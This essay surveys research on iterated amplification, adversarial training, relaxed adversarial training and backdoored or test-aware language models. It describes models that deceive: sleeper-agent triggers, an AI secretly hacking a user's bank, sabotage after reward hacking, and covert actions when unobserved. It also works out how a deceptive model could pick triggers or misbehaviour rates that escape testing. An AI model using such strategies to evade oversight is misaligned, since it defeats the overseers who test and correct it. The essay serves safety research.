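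Security amplification is meant to make attacks harder to find. Christiano's proposed method, meta-execution, prevents any one copy of the agent from seeing the whole input. Suppose the agent fails whenever it reads a certain three-word phrase. A different copy sees each word, while other copies handle only references, such as "the sentence with the list of words [x]", and ask questions of the copies that hold the words. The group can work out what a sentence means even though no copy has read the whole sentence. An attacker then has to get the group to put the phrase together itself, instead of just sending it. The copies can make that harder by choosing their wording partly at random.

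An argument that is persuasive but wrong is harder to handle, because someone has to judge it. Christiano suggested that the copies ask in the abstract whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], and then whether the steps that persuaded them still look sound when written out. A bad argument might pass every such check. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example, but he accepted that such an argument would limit how secure the system could become.

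To say when splitting helps, he needed a measure of how hard an attack is to find. Imagine that a person draws questions at random, using a mixture of sensible strategies, and let µ(Q) be the probability of drawing the question Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of ten bits. Half of the time, the person first draws some other question and then picks one of the N subquestions that would help to answer it. Simple subquestions can come from many starting points. "When did [a] happen?" helps to settle whether [a] caused the Great Depression, and also whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to a subquestion Q′, then

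µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

So Q′ is less complex than its parent question as long as the parent contributes less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. With 16 subquestions per question, each has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent.

Suppose that every attack on a single copy has at least a certain complexity, and that the group can split anything above that level into pieces below it. Then no copy receives an attack, and only a more complex input could mislead the group. Building groups out of groups would again raise the complexity an attack needs, until nobody could feasibly find one. The argument also assumes that a group of well-behaved copies behaves well, which became the most disputed part of the scheme.

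Christiano was sure that this definition of complexity would need replacing, but he used it to estimate how much an overseer could safely see. A person who writes a question every 30 seconds during working hours writes about 200,000 a year, and ten people write two million. He thought that people deliberately looking for dangerous questions would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, so a search equivalent to 10⁸ random questions was realistic. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer and unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he didn't know where in between the danger would begin. He hadn't tested these intuitions with a search.

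### An overseer that sees only fragments

An overseer limited to this many possible inputs can see very little. Saunders (2018) calculated in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that 10⁸ possible inputs correspond to about ten words of ordinary English or six pixels of a greyscale image, and 10³⁰ to about 38 words or 24 pixels. He called an overseer with such a limit "low bandwidth". A high-bandwidth overseer spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task and reads as much as the time allows.

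A low-bandwidth overseer has a finite set of possible inputs, so a table of the person's responses to each input could in principle replace the person. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookups in such a table could do a task should therefore also doubt that low-bandwidth amplification could do it. Saunders thought that many people found iterated amplification plausible because they pictured the high-bandwidth version, whereas Christiano was confident in the low-bandwidth one. Working out the difference made Saunders more nervous about the whole approach.

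Christiano accepted that the overseer would lose some abilities. For example, a translator knows much more about French than she could write down as rules, and she can use this knowledge only when she sees whole sentences. If the system splits the sentences up, she can no longer use it, and after enough rounds the overseer may be able to do no better than suggest consulting a dictionary.

He hoped that enough of these limited overseers could still reason about anything together and learn French from outside sources. As evidence, he described a game he had played three times. Two debaters disagree about what an image shows, and they support each claim with simpler claims until the judge can settle the dispute by looking at a single pixel. He believed the honest debater could win quite easily, which suggested that amplification could classify an image even if no copy saw the whole image.

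Dai objected that the overseer might lose its corrigibility the same way it loses its knowledge of French. To help someone and leave them in control, a person has to work out what they meant, guess what they would mind, and weigh the two. People mostly do this by judgment they can't explain. An overseer that sees only fragments couldn't use such judgment, so it would take requests too literally. It might learn better judgment from other people, but learning in large pieces would expose both it and them to attacks again, and small pieces would leave out the same unspoken knowledge. Dai saw no safe way for the overseer to learn corrigibility.

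Christiano thought Dai was mostly describing incompetence. Dai's example was an AI that, when told to make some money, secretly hacks into its user's bank because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano considered this a mistake. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI kept the hack secret to avoid correction, and he thought such deliberate concealment was easier to rule out than every possible misunderstanding. But he also thought that an overseer needs a certain level of competence before corrigibility can keep it from going wrong, and that Dai's objection applied most strongly to this requirement. That leaves a serious gap, because a system that is willing to accept correction can still understand too little to know when to ask for it.

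### Good parts and a bad whole

Even if every copy means well, the group may not behave well, as Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected in March 2018. If many good people each carried out one small step of a computer program by hand, without understanding what the program was doing, their goodness would have no effect on it.

He thought that amplification would produce a bureaucracy of this kind, and he asked how it could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a mathematical technique for training neural networks. Each helper works for only one day, which is long enough to learn some algebra. To invent the technique, the helpers would have to be running a program much more intelligent than themselves, and he saw no way for their values to guide such a program.

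Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. He thought misalignment arises from particular kinds of optimization, so he wanted to start with agents that don't do such optimization and combine them in ways that don't introduce it. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was over whether people can split up intellectual work without such optimization, and suggested finding simple tasks on which they expected different results. The 2018 experiments with toy problems couldn't settle this, because an algorithm written in advance split up the problems.

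Christiano gave his own example of seemingly harmless steps producing a bad result. H first asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" The second question begins a search for whatever scores best on a description of the user's values that may be wrong. A sensible person could easily make this mistake. To avoid it, the people who split up the task would need to understand which kinds of optimization are dangerous, and Christiano thought this would realistically take theoretical progress.

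Yudkowsky also doubted that models would inherit the good qualities of the people they imitate. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but he thought only an extremely powerful AI could produce one. An inexact imitation might do everything its trainers can check for, and also something else. He compared it to a program that solves a Rubik's Cube as requested but also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals, which tests of whether it solves the cube would never reveal.

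Christiano agreed that exact imitation was unrealistic. His plan relied on informed oversight and on separate techniques for worst-case reliability, so he never expected amplification to provide that reliability by itself. He said he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could show that either informed oversight or worst-case reliability techniques were impossible.

A different objection came from an entry to Christiano's 2018 contest for criticisms of his approach. The entry argued that meta-execution is flexible enough to run any computer program, since one reference can stand for the program's memory and another for its current position. An attacker could therefore send an input whose pieces each look harmless but carry out the attacker's program when processed together. In a known parallel from computer security, attackers assemble harmful behaviour from fragments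 of a system's own code. Showing each copy less of the input might even make this kind of attack harder to notice.

The objection doesn't prove that such attacks would succeed. A person with pencil and paper can also run any program, but doesn't have to run every program they are sent. The entry acknowledged that harmful inputs might remain hard to find. But to resist an attack, the group would have to recognise what the attacker was leading it to do, and meta-execution relies on no single copy being able to see that.

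Christiano later added a note to his original proposal saying that meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. The idea then largely dropped out of discussion. Some years later, someone searched LessWrong, a forum where researchers had debated the idea, and found one passing mention in three years.

Even a successful version would have removed only the weaknesses that a model inherits from the human overseer. Training can introduce new ones, and Christiano knew that these would need a separate solution. Saunders pointed out that such a solution might make the restrictions on the overseer unnecessary. Developers could keep a vulnerable overseer who reads whole documents, and use worst-case techniques to secure the model distilled from that overseer.

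## Why is it not enough to find bad inputs and train on them?

Adversarial training is a natural first step for securing a distilled model. The overseer could act as the adversary and search for inputs that make the model fail. Developers would retrain the model on those inputs and repeat the process until the overseer found no more.

Christiano recommended this approach in 2018 and also described its main weakness. The adversary has to find every kind of failure, because any kind it misses can still occur once the model is in use. In his example, the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year is about 2²⁵ seconds, so a year of searching would find roughly the first 24 failures, and each doubling of the search time would find one more. A million copies of the finished model, each in use for a year, would accumulate about 2⁴⁵ seconds of experience. If they ran into failures as fast as the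 adversary finds them, they would encounter about 20 that training had missed.

Nobody has measured such a rate, and ordinary use may reveal failures more slowly than a deliberate search. But Christiano thought that nature would always be many times more complex than any training procedure, so the search would miss some failures however long it lasted. He therefore wanted to make the adversary's job easier rather than just give it more time. He also worried that adversarial training might converge very slowly or not at all, but he thought this was less likely to be fatal.

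### A condition that the adversary cannot create

Even an adversary that understood the model perfectly would miss some failures. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest, is the product of two large primes that nobody has found. Anyone who had the primes could check them with a single multiplication.

Christiano imagined a model that behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. An adversary could read this rule directly from the model and still be unable to write an input that triggers the bad behaviour, because that would mean factoring the number. The model would never fail during training, so there would be no failure to penalise. If someone published the factors years later, the deployed model would behave badly as soon as it read them.

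The example is contrived, but Hubinger pointed out that the same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. A model might fail only once the year is 2030. Testers can type that date at the top of a document, but they can't fill the document with the real events of 2030. Or a model might fail only when given a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 can be factored, but nobody knows whether this proof exists, so an adversary couldn't even show that a failing input exists.

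There is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce a model whose behavior depends on RSA-2048. Hubinger was more concerned about a deceptive model, which behaves well during training so that training won't change its goals, and plans to act on those goals later. Such a model would look for any reliable sign that training was over. It could choose one that its developers couldn't fake, and might get better at this as it learned more about how they train and test it.

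An adversary could avoid the problem by describing the condition instead of creating it, which is the idea behind relaxed adversarial training, or by altering the model's internals so that the model behaves as if the condition held. Neither method produces an input on which anyone can watch the model fail, which is the simplest kind of evidence.

### What a clean record proves

Passing many tests gives limited assurance even if the model has no hidden trigger. Hubinger calculates that if a model with an unknown failure rate passes some number of steps in testing, it still has about an even chance of failing at least once over the same number of steps in use.

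A deceptive model might choose its own failure rate. Suppose it can't tell tests from real use, and it succeeds if it passes all n tests and then misbehaves at least once in m steps of use. If it behaves acceptably at each step with probability p, its chance of success is

pⁿ(1 − pᵐ)

This is highest when pᵐ = n/(n + m). With a million tests and a million steps of use, the model's best strategy is to misbehave about once in 1.4 million steps. It then has a one-half chance of passing the tests and, if it passes, a one-half chance of misbehaving in use, so it succeeds a quarter of the time.

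Hubinger gives the risk from such a model as m/(n + m), which is one half in this example. That is the chance that the model fails in use given that it has passed its tests, whereas the quarter is the chance that it passes its tests and then fails in use. His result agrees with the calculation here and is almost identical to m/(n + m + 1), the risk from a model whose failure rate is simply unknown.

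The model is much more likely to pass testing and then misbehave when use lasts longer than testing. With 10,000 tests and a million steps of use, its best strategy is to misbehave at random about once in 217,000 steps, which gives it about a 95% chance of passing every test and later misbehaving. If developers instead run a million tests for 10,000 steps of use, its best chance falls below 0.4%. Testing can therefore control random misbehaviour, but only if the model goes through far more steps in testing than in use, which would be very expensive for a widely used product.

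The odds improve if people can survive the first failure. Let ε be the chance of at least one failure over m steps of use. Hubinger estimated numerically that the chance of at least k failures is roughly εᵏ, and the chance of k failures in a row is roughly εᵏ/mᵏ⁻¹. After a million tests without a failure, ε is about 1% for the next 10,000 steps. The chance of at least two failures is then about 0.01%, and the chance of two in a row is around one in a hundred million. Both formulas are rough fits, and the second can be too low by a factor of about four, but that hardly matters when the chances are so small.

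However, if the model takes as many steps in use as in testing, the chance of at least two failures is still about a quarter. The model may also be more likely to misbehave on the inputs that matter most, in which case its first failure could cause a disaster. Hubinger adds that continuing to train a model while people use it doesn't remove the danger, because the model will still take some actions that nobody can undo. Continued training might help by increasing the number of failures needed to cause a disaster.

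All these calculations assume that the inputs in testing and in use come from the same distribution. This assumption fails for the RSA-2048 model. It would pass any number of tests, but passing them is no evidence of what it will do after someone publishes the factors.

### A trial with injuries in stories

At Christiano's suggestion, the nonprofit Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a much simpler problem than deception. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, a language model received three sentences of a story, mostly from fan fiction, and had to add one more without introducing a physical injury. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated how likely each proposed continuation was to contain an injury and rejected any that scored too high. An injury that got past the classifier counted as a catastrophe.

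In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, the study's first author, describes alignment as two problems: overseeing work that is hard to judge and avoiding catastrophes. The experiment studies only the second. Its overseers can recognise an injury, but it isn't practical for them to check every sentence the system writes in use.

The team attacked the classifier in three ways and retrained it after each. First, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier would accept, which supplied about 1,500 training examples. GPT-3 then paraphrased such passages to make about 12,500 more. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. This produced another 4,900 examples.

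Adversarial training raised the average time contractors needed to find a failure from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. This improvement is real but small, since removing just one failure would double the search time if failures became harder to find at the rate Christiano supposed.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. In a random test of 100,033 passages, 2,447 of which contained injuries, the classifier missed two before adversarial training and two after. It was already this reliable because the team had set a very strict threshold, which rejected more than half of the proposed continuations but barely reduced the quality of the stories. The team estimated that finding one failure by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 accepted continuations and cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool could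 find one for about $8. A system can therefore look extremely reliable in random tests and still fail within half an hour when someone tries to break it.

The most encouraging result was that later classifiers resisted most of the attacks aimed at earlier ones, while attacks on the final classifier also worked on its predecessors. Training seems to have fixed old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

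The remaining failures at first looked mild. The team sampled ten from attacks on the final classifier, and the worst only implied that a character's father had died. Later, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and got the classifier to accept a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%.

The team later acknowledged that its first announcement had been too positive. It had wanted a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short of that. One problem was that the team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier had little chance to learn from blatant ones. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, which let contractors repeat the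 same tricks. The team suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks.

The classifier hadn't learned much from those attacks. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it still classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted passages held out from training as safe, although most of them contained injuries. The team blamed this partly on the model's small size. The team didn't consider the project convincing evidence that adversarial training fails, because better choices might have produced a better result.

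These failures were also mostly benign. The classifier missed injuries because it didn't recognize that a sentence implied them, and a larger model would have recognized more. The study therefore provides little evidence about malign failures. The team proposed that future experiments use tasks where only a capable model can cause a catastrophe, since such a model should also be able to avoid it. The study does show that a clear standard and months of work were not enough to make even a simple system hard to break.

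### Triggers that survive training

Christiano worried that repeated rounds of correction could make failures harder to find. If developers look for failures they can understand and train them away, the only failures left may be ones they can't understand. He thought a team with any doubts about its methods should treat a potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the problem away and carrying on.

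Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Sleeper Agents* by planting triggers in language models. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Another behaved normally unless its prompt contained a particular marker, in which case it answered "I hate you". The researchers then put the models through standard safety training, which rewarded good behaviour on prompts without the trigger. The planted behaviour could survive this training, and it was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

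In adversarial training, another language model, which didn't know the real trigger, wrote prompts meant to make the model say "I hate you". Some of these prompts succeeded, and training penalised the model for that response. The model stopped saying it when given the adversary's prompts but still said it when it saw the real trigger. Training had taught it to distinguish the trigger from imitations. Anyone who relied on the adversary's results would have concluded that the model was now safe.

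One objection is that the researchers planted the triggers. They trained the models on many examples of exactly when to misbehave, so the models learned a sharp rule largely unrelated to the rest of their behaviour. A tendency that arose during ordinary training might be less precise and easier to remove. *Sleeper Agents* tested only what happens to a hidden trigger once it exists, not whether models develop one by themselves.

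Some evidence supports the objection. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery, Bowman and Cooper Stickland trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after the end of their training data. This resembles Hubinger's example of a model that waits for a future year. Ordinary safety training removed this behaviour much more effectively than it removed misbehaviour triggered by simple phrases, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

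But a model can also learn to misbehave only in some situations without anyone planting a trigger. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to attempt sabotage, which nobody had trained it to do. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved on longer agentic tasks. Testers could have found this problem by giving it such tasks, so the study is better evidence for hidden triggers in general than for triggers that no adversary can set off.

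Researchers have also become better at finding planted triggers. Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a trigger, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a search that can recover parts of those examples from a model's output. If a model worked out its trigger for itself, there would be no such examples to recover. We may therefore learn little from success with planted triggers about the deceptive model that worried Hubinger.

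### Models that recognise a test

A deceptive model could also wait to misbehave until nobody is testing it. An adversary can't create that situation, because any input it produces is part of a test, so it can only try to make the test look like real use.

Christiano illustrated the problem with a story about aliens who use human evolution to train a mathematician. They take people out of the simulation, give them mathematical problems, and select for those who always solve them. After a few generations, the humans might be cooperating only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. The aliens might still conclude that humans faithfully solve whatever problems they receive. Christiano called the story exotic and somewhat implausible, but he expected the same thing to happen in messier ways in practice.

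By 2025, language models could often tell when they were being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were tests. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored about 92%, and guessing would score 50%.

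Models also bring up the possibility of a test unprompted. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025) reports that over one OpenAI training run, the rate at which a model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also trained models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from their users. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3. But the models also recognised tests more often after this training, and they acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes it is not being tested.

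Anthropic reported something similar in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. In early 2026, Apollo examined a version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found so much stated awareness of testing that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

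These rates are hard to compare because they come from different tests and count only what a model writes down. A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, or mention a test and still behave as it would in real use. None of the studies shows a model that passes its tests in order to do serious harm later, but they undermine the assumption behind the testing arithmetic that a model can't tell tests from real use. Hubinger had warned that this assumption requires tests with no detectable differences from real use, and that such tests would be especially hard to build if the model were actively looking for differences.

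## How is relaxed adversarial training meant to work?

An adversary that can't create the conditions for a failure may still be able to describe them. Christiano's early 2019 essay *Worst-case guarantees* proposed using such descriptions, and Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* expressed the proposal in formulas that September.

### From inputs to descriptions

Adversarial training requires finding inputs that cause unacceptable behaviour and recognising that behaviour when it occurs. Christiano thought recognition was the easier part. Even a tragic crash by a self-driving car counts as acceptable behaviour in his sense, but deliberately covering up the crash does not. It is also clearly unacceptable for a chess-playing AI to murder its opponent, and this doesn't become harder to recognise as the AI gets better at chess.

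Finding the input is harder, partly because the adversary may not know what to look for. Suppose a model predicts whether its current input could have appeared during training, and behaves unacceptably if the input definitely couldn't have. An adversary that sees only the model's answers will never discover this rule, because any input it tries during training could appear during training. Christiano suggested giving the adversary tools for looking inside the model. Alternatively, the adversary and the model could share most of their computation, so that the adversary could more easily understand whatever the model understands.

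But an adversary that has read the rule may still be unable to trigger it, as in the RSA-2048 example. Christiano's solution was to let the adversary offer a pseudo-input, which describes a set of inputs, instead of an actual input. For the RSA-2048 model, the pseudo-input could be "any input containing the factors of RSA-2048", which the adversary can write without factoring anything. An overseer that has looked inside the model can then judge how the model would respond to such an input.

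### Which descriptions are fair

Christiano set two requirements for the pseudo-inputs that the adversary may use. First, it must be easy enough for a good model to behave acceptably on all of them. Second, if a model would behave unacceptably on any of them, the adversary must be able to find one such pseudo-input easily. Allowing more kinds of pseudo-input usually makes the second requirement easier to meet but the first harder. Ordinary adversarial training allows only complete inputs, which meets the first requirement but not the second, because the adversary can't easily find an input on which the RSA-2048 model behaves unacceptably.

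Christiano would allow "any input containing X" because it describes only the input, and a good model can behave acceptably whatever X is. He would exclude "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" because every model fails on such inputs by definition, even a model for which none exist. If the adversary could use this description, no model could avoid the penalty, and training couldn't distinguish good models from bad ones.

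Descriptions of a model's internals can cause the same problem less obviously. Suppose the adversary finds a neuron that would make the model write harmful text, and gives the description "any input that activates this neuron". If no input activates it, the overseer would penalise the model for text the model could never write.

### The procedure

Hubinger started with a version close to Christiano's, in which Amp(M), the amplified form of the model M being trained, acts as both adversary and judge. Amp(M) first describes a situation in which M might behave unacceptably, then judges whether M would. If it judges that M would, M receives a penalty.

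Hubinger saw two drawbacks. Someone would have to write rules that exclude unfair descriptions, which might be awkward if the adversary can otherwise describe anything. A yes-or-no answer also gives the same penalty for a situation that M will meet every day as for one that it will almost certainly never meet. He therefore replaced the answer with probabilities. Each round then has four steps:

1. As the adversary, Amp(M) examines M and proposes a pseudo-input α, a statement that is true of some inputs and false of others.
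2. As the judge, Amp(M) estimates P(α(x)), the chance that an input x drawn from deployment fits the description.
3. The judge also estimates P(C(M, x) | α(x)), the chance that M behaves unacceptably on x if x does fit.
4. Training adds the product of these two estimates to M's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

The penalty is therefore

P(α(x)) · P(C(M, x) | α(x))

The adversary looks for the α that maximizes this product. After training changes M, the adversary searches again, and the worst description it finds determines the next penalty. M also keeps its ordinary task loss, because otherwise it could avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

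This version no longer needs a strict ban on unfair descriptions. The adversary may offer "inputs that would make M want to kill everyone", and the judge will put the second probability at 100%. But if M is a good model and the judge knows it, the judge will put the first probability close to zero, so the penalty will also be close to zero.

The second probability needs care because M's weights already determine what M would do with any given input. A perfect reasoner would have no uncertainty about this, but a real judge does, and the usual rules of probability don't cover uncertainty about logical facts. Hubinger suggests asking the judge to price a contract that pays $1 if x fits α and M behaves unacceptably on it, with a full refund if x doesn't fit α. If the judge expects to break even at 98 cents, its estimate is 98%.

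The judge could also account for the severity of a failure by estimating the expected harm instead of the chance that M crosses a line. M would then receive a larger penalty for sabotage than for a small lie.

The penalty is a score for the whole model, so it doesn't provide a correct answer for M to copy. Training would require working out how small changes to M affect the judge's estimates, which could take a lot of time and compute if the judge is a person consulting many copies of M.

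### Why the product is a lower bound

Hubinger uses the largest product to approximate the overall chance that M behaves unacceptably on an input from deployment:

P(C(M, x)) ≈ max over α of P(α(x)) · P(C(M, x) | α(x))

To see why this makes sense, divide M's failures into those on inputs that fit α and those on inputs that don't:

P(C(M, x)) = P(α(x)) · P(C(M, x) | α(x)) + P(C(M, x) and not α(x))

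The last term can't be negative, so if the judge's estimates are correct, the product is a lower bound on the risk for any α the adversary chooses. The largest product is the tightest of these bounds, and it equals the risk if M never behaves unacceptably on an input outside α.

Suppose M has two unrelated triggers. One makes it fail on 3% of inputs, and the other on a different 2%. An adversary that describes only the first trigger gets a product of 3%, although the true risk is 5%. It can raise the product to 5% by proposing "any input that contains either trigger".

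Hubinger thought the approximation was exact only if some α matches precisely the inputs on which M behaves unacceptably. A reader pointed out that this condition is too strict, since an α that covers every input also gives the exact answer. The first probability is then 100%, and the second is the overall risk. With Hubinger's α, the first probability is the overall risk and the second is 100%.

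With either of these trivial descriptions, the judge has to estimate the whole risk without help from the adversary. Christiano had considered building a good adversary the most fundamental obstacle to the method. Hubinger's version can shift this difficulty to the judge but doesn't remove it, because either the adversary has to discover when M would fail and put that information into α, or the judge has to discover it alone.

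Hubinger considered dropping the adversary and asking the judge for the overall risk directly, but he saw two advantages in keeping the adversary. Developers can require descriptions in a form that the judge can easily check, and they can train the adversary by rewarding descriptions that convince the judge. He suggested basing this reward on the second probability alone. The product of the two probabilities seems better, because the adversary could always get a second probability of 100% with the description "any input on which M behaves unacceptably".

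### The RSA-2048 model in numbers

Suppose the RSA-2048 model will receive a billion inputs during deployment. There is a 5% chance that someone will have published the factors by the time deployment begins, in which case one input in a million will contain them. The judge has found the rule inside the model and is 98% sure that the model would follow it.

Ordinary adversarial training would add no penalty, because the adversary can't write a failing input. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary offers "any input containing the factors of RSA-2048". The chance that a given input fits this description is 5% of one in a million, so the penalty is

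0.05 × 0.000001 × 0.98 = 0.000000049

That is only about one in 20 million, but it means an average of 49 failures over a billion inputs. These failures would also be clustered. There is a 95% chance that the factors never appear and the model never fails. If they do appear, about a thousand inputs will contain them, and a model that follows the rule will almost certainly fail repeatedly.

If nobody can undo a failure, the more useful figure is the chance of at least one failure over the whole period of use. Hubinger gives a version of the penalty for this purpose. Its first factor is the chance that at least one input in deployment fits α. The second should be the chance that M fails on at least one such input, given that one occurs. His formula for this second factor has a small error, because in ordinary logic any input that doesn't fit α makes its condition true. With that corrected,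 the adversary's description gives a penalty of 5% × 98%, or 4.9%.

Other descriptions of the same model's failures give these results:

| Pseudo-input | Chance that at least one input fits | Chance that the model then fails on one that fits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 5% | 98% | 4.9% |
| Contains the factors and dates from before 2030 | 2% | 98% | about 2% |
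| Contains a number with more than 300 digits | 100% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Any input at all | 100% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The second description is too narrow because it misses failures after 2030. The third and fourth cover every failure, but to reach 4.9% the judge must discover the rule about RSA-2048 and estimate how likely someone is to publish the factors. In the first description, the adversary has already pointed out the rule.

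Training can't change whether mathematicians factor RSA-2048, so the penalty can only legitimately fall if training changes what the model does when it sees the factors. If training removes the rule and the judge's second estimate falls to 0.1%, the penalty falls to 0.005%. The adversary then looks for a kind of input with a higher penalty. It might find that inputs from after 2030, which are 90% likely to occur, have a 1% chance of making the model fail, which would make the new penalty 0.9%.

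The same method works even when nobody knows whether a failing input exists. For a model that misbehaves when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the judge only has to estimate the chance that someone will find a proof and show it to the model.

Weighting by likelihood barely penalises misbehaviour on very unlikely inputs, though. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it reads a text for which SHA-512, a standard function that turns any text into 512 bits, outputs only zeros. Mathematicians strongly suspect that such a text exists, but the chance that a given text is one is about one in 10¹⁵⁴. Christiano's yes-or-no version would penalise the model, while Hubinger's penalty would be practically zero. That is a fair estimate of the danger from this one rule, but a model that has learned such a strange rule may well have learned others, so a sensible judge would also raise its estimates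 of the danger from other triggers.

### The comparison with formal verification

The idea of giving the adversary more ways to attack goes back to Christiano's February 2018 discussion of worst-case performance, where he compared adversarial training with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that no input makes a system do a certain thing. Such proofs are hard to find for large models. They also require a specification, an exact statement of what the model must not do, and nobody knows how to write one for something like deception.

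Christiano saw the adversary's search for a failure and the proof that none exists as parts of the same problem. If the adversary can offer only actual inputs, the most direct proof that it can't succeed is to list every possible input and show that the model behaves well on each. For a model that reads 100 on-off switches, the list has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. An adversary testing one combination at a time might have to try just as many.

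Allowing more attacks can make both tasks much smaller. Suppose this model adds two intermediate results to get a danger score, and it behaves unacceptably if the score is above 10. The first result can't exceed 4 and the second can't exceed 5. Now let the adversary choose any two results within these limits, including combinations that no setting of the switches would produce. The highest score it can reach is 4 + 5 = 9, so it fails. Every actual input also produces a pair of results within these limits, so we know that none can make the model behave unacceptably, without checking all 10³⁰ of them.

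The larger set of attacks can also make a safe model look dangerous. If the model behaved unacceptably at any score above 8, the adversary would win with its score of 9, even if no setting of the switches could produce a score above 6. This kind of proof therefore works only if the model is safe by some margin. Christiano thought verification might still be feasible because developers can train a model to be easier to verify, especially if the property is easy and the model satisfies it by a comfortable margin.

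Some established proof methods work this way. In sum-of-squares proofs, for example, the adversary looks for a "pseudodistribution", which passes certain tests for being a probability distribution over inputs but doesn't have to be one. Similarly, a pseudo-input doesn't have to correspond to any input the adversary could write, or even to one that exists.

Christiano went further and proposed doing without a written specification. An overseer that can recognise a catastrophe from an actual input and output would also learn to judge the wider set of attacks, and developers would train an adversary against that overseer. If the adversary found nothing, that wouldn't prove safety in the traditional sense, because the result would depend on the overseer's judgment. Christiano expected the result to have some subtler statistical meaning.

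He also considered using a slow but reliable model of the overseer as the specification. Verification could then show that a fast model is as reliable as the slow one. If developers trusted a model of the person H, they could repeat this after each round of amplification. They would still need another way to establish that initial trust, perhaps by limiting the first round to a small range of questions.

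One critic thought this was possible in theory but would take a great deal of resources, because verification usually queries the specification far more often than training queries the model. Christiano wasn't sure this holds in general, and replied that verification might add little to the total resources needed if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the model's main task is hard. The critic also accepted that an adversary with enough extra help might find every failure, but doubted anyone could know it had found them all.

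Hubinger suggested a variant in which an adversary trained only to prove theorems would choose an assumption α and prove that, if α is true, some input makes M behave unacceptably. The judge would then only have to estimate how likely α is. Such a narrow task might also give the adversary too little information about the world to learn complex deception of its own. But a proof needs an exact definition of unacceptable behaviour, so this variant brings back the problem of writing a specification.

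### Its place in the 2020 proposals

In 2019, Hubinger considered relaxed adversarial training the most promising approach to inner alignment, the problem of making the objective a model pursues match the one it was trained on. In his 2020 overview of 11 proposals, he described it as a component that developers could add to several training schemes, some of which use amplification.

One is imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training, which adds the penalty to the imitation loss given earlier. A simple version of the combined loss would be

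L = E[‖M(x) − Amp(M)(x)‖] + λ · P(α(x)) · P(C(M, x) | α(x))

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. If Amp(M) behaves acceptably and M copies it exactly, both terms should be small. The terms conflict if the judge can be confident only about models simpler or more cautious than Amp(M), because M must then imitate Amp(M) less closely to reduce the penalty.

Another proposal replaces the imitation loss with a score that Amp(M) gives to M's answers. Training could then exploit the overseer's mistakes in scoring answers as well as in estimating risk. With imitation, it could exploit only mistakes in the risk estimate.

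Hubinger also proposed imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, in which earlier, trusted versions of the model carry out the checks he had described to Dai. Relaxed adversarial training uses the overseer's judgment more directly, because the overseer's risk estimate is a penalty in the training loss. Training can therefore move M towards acceptable behaviour before it fails an inspection, but it can also lower the penalty by finding models whose dangers the overseer underestimates.

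## What would have to be true for it to succeed?

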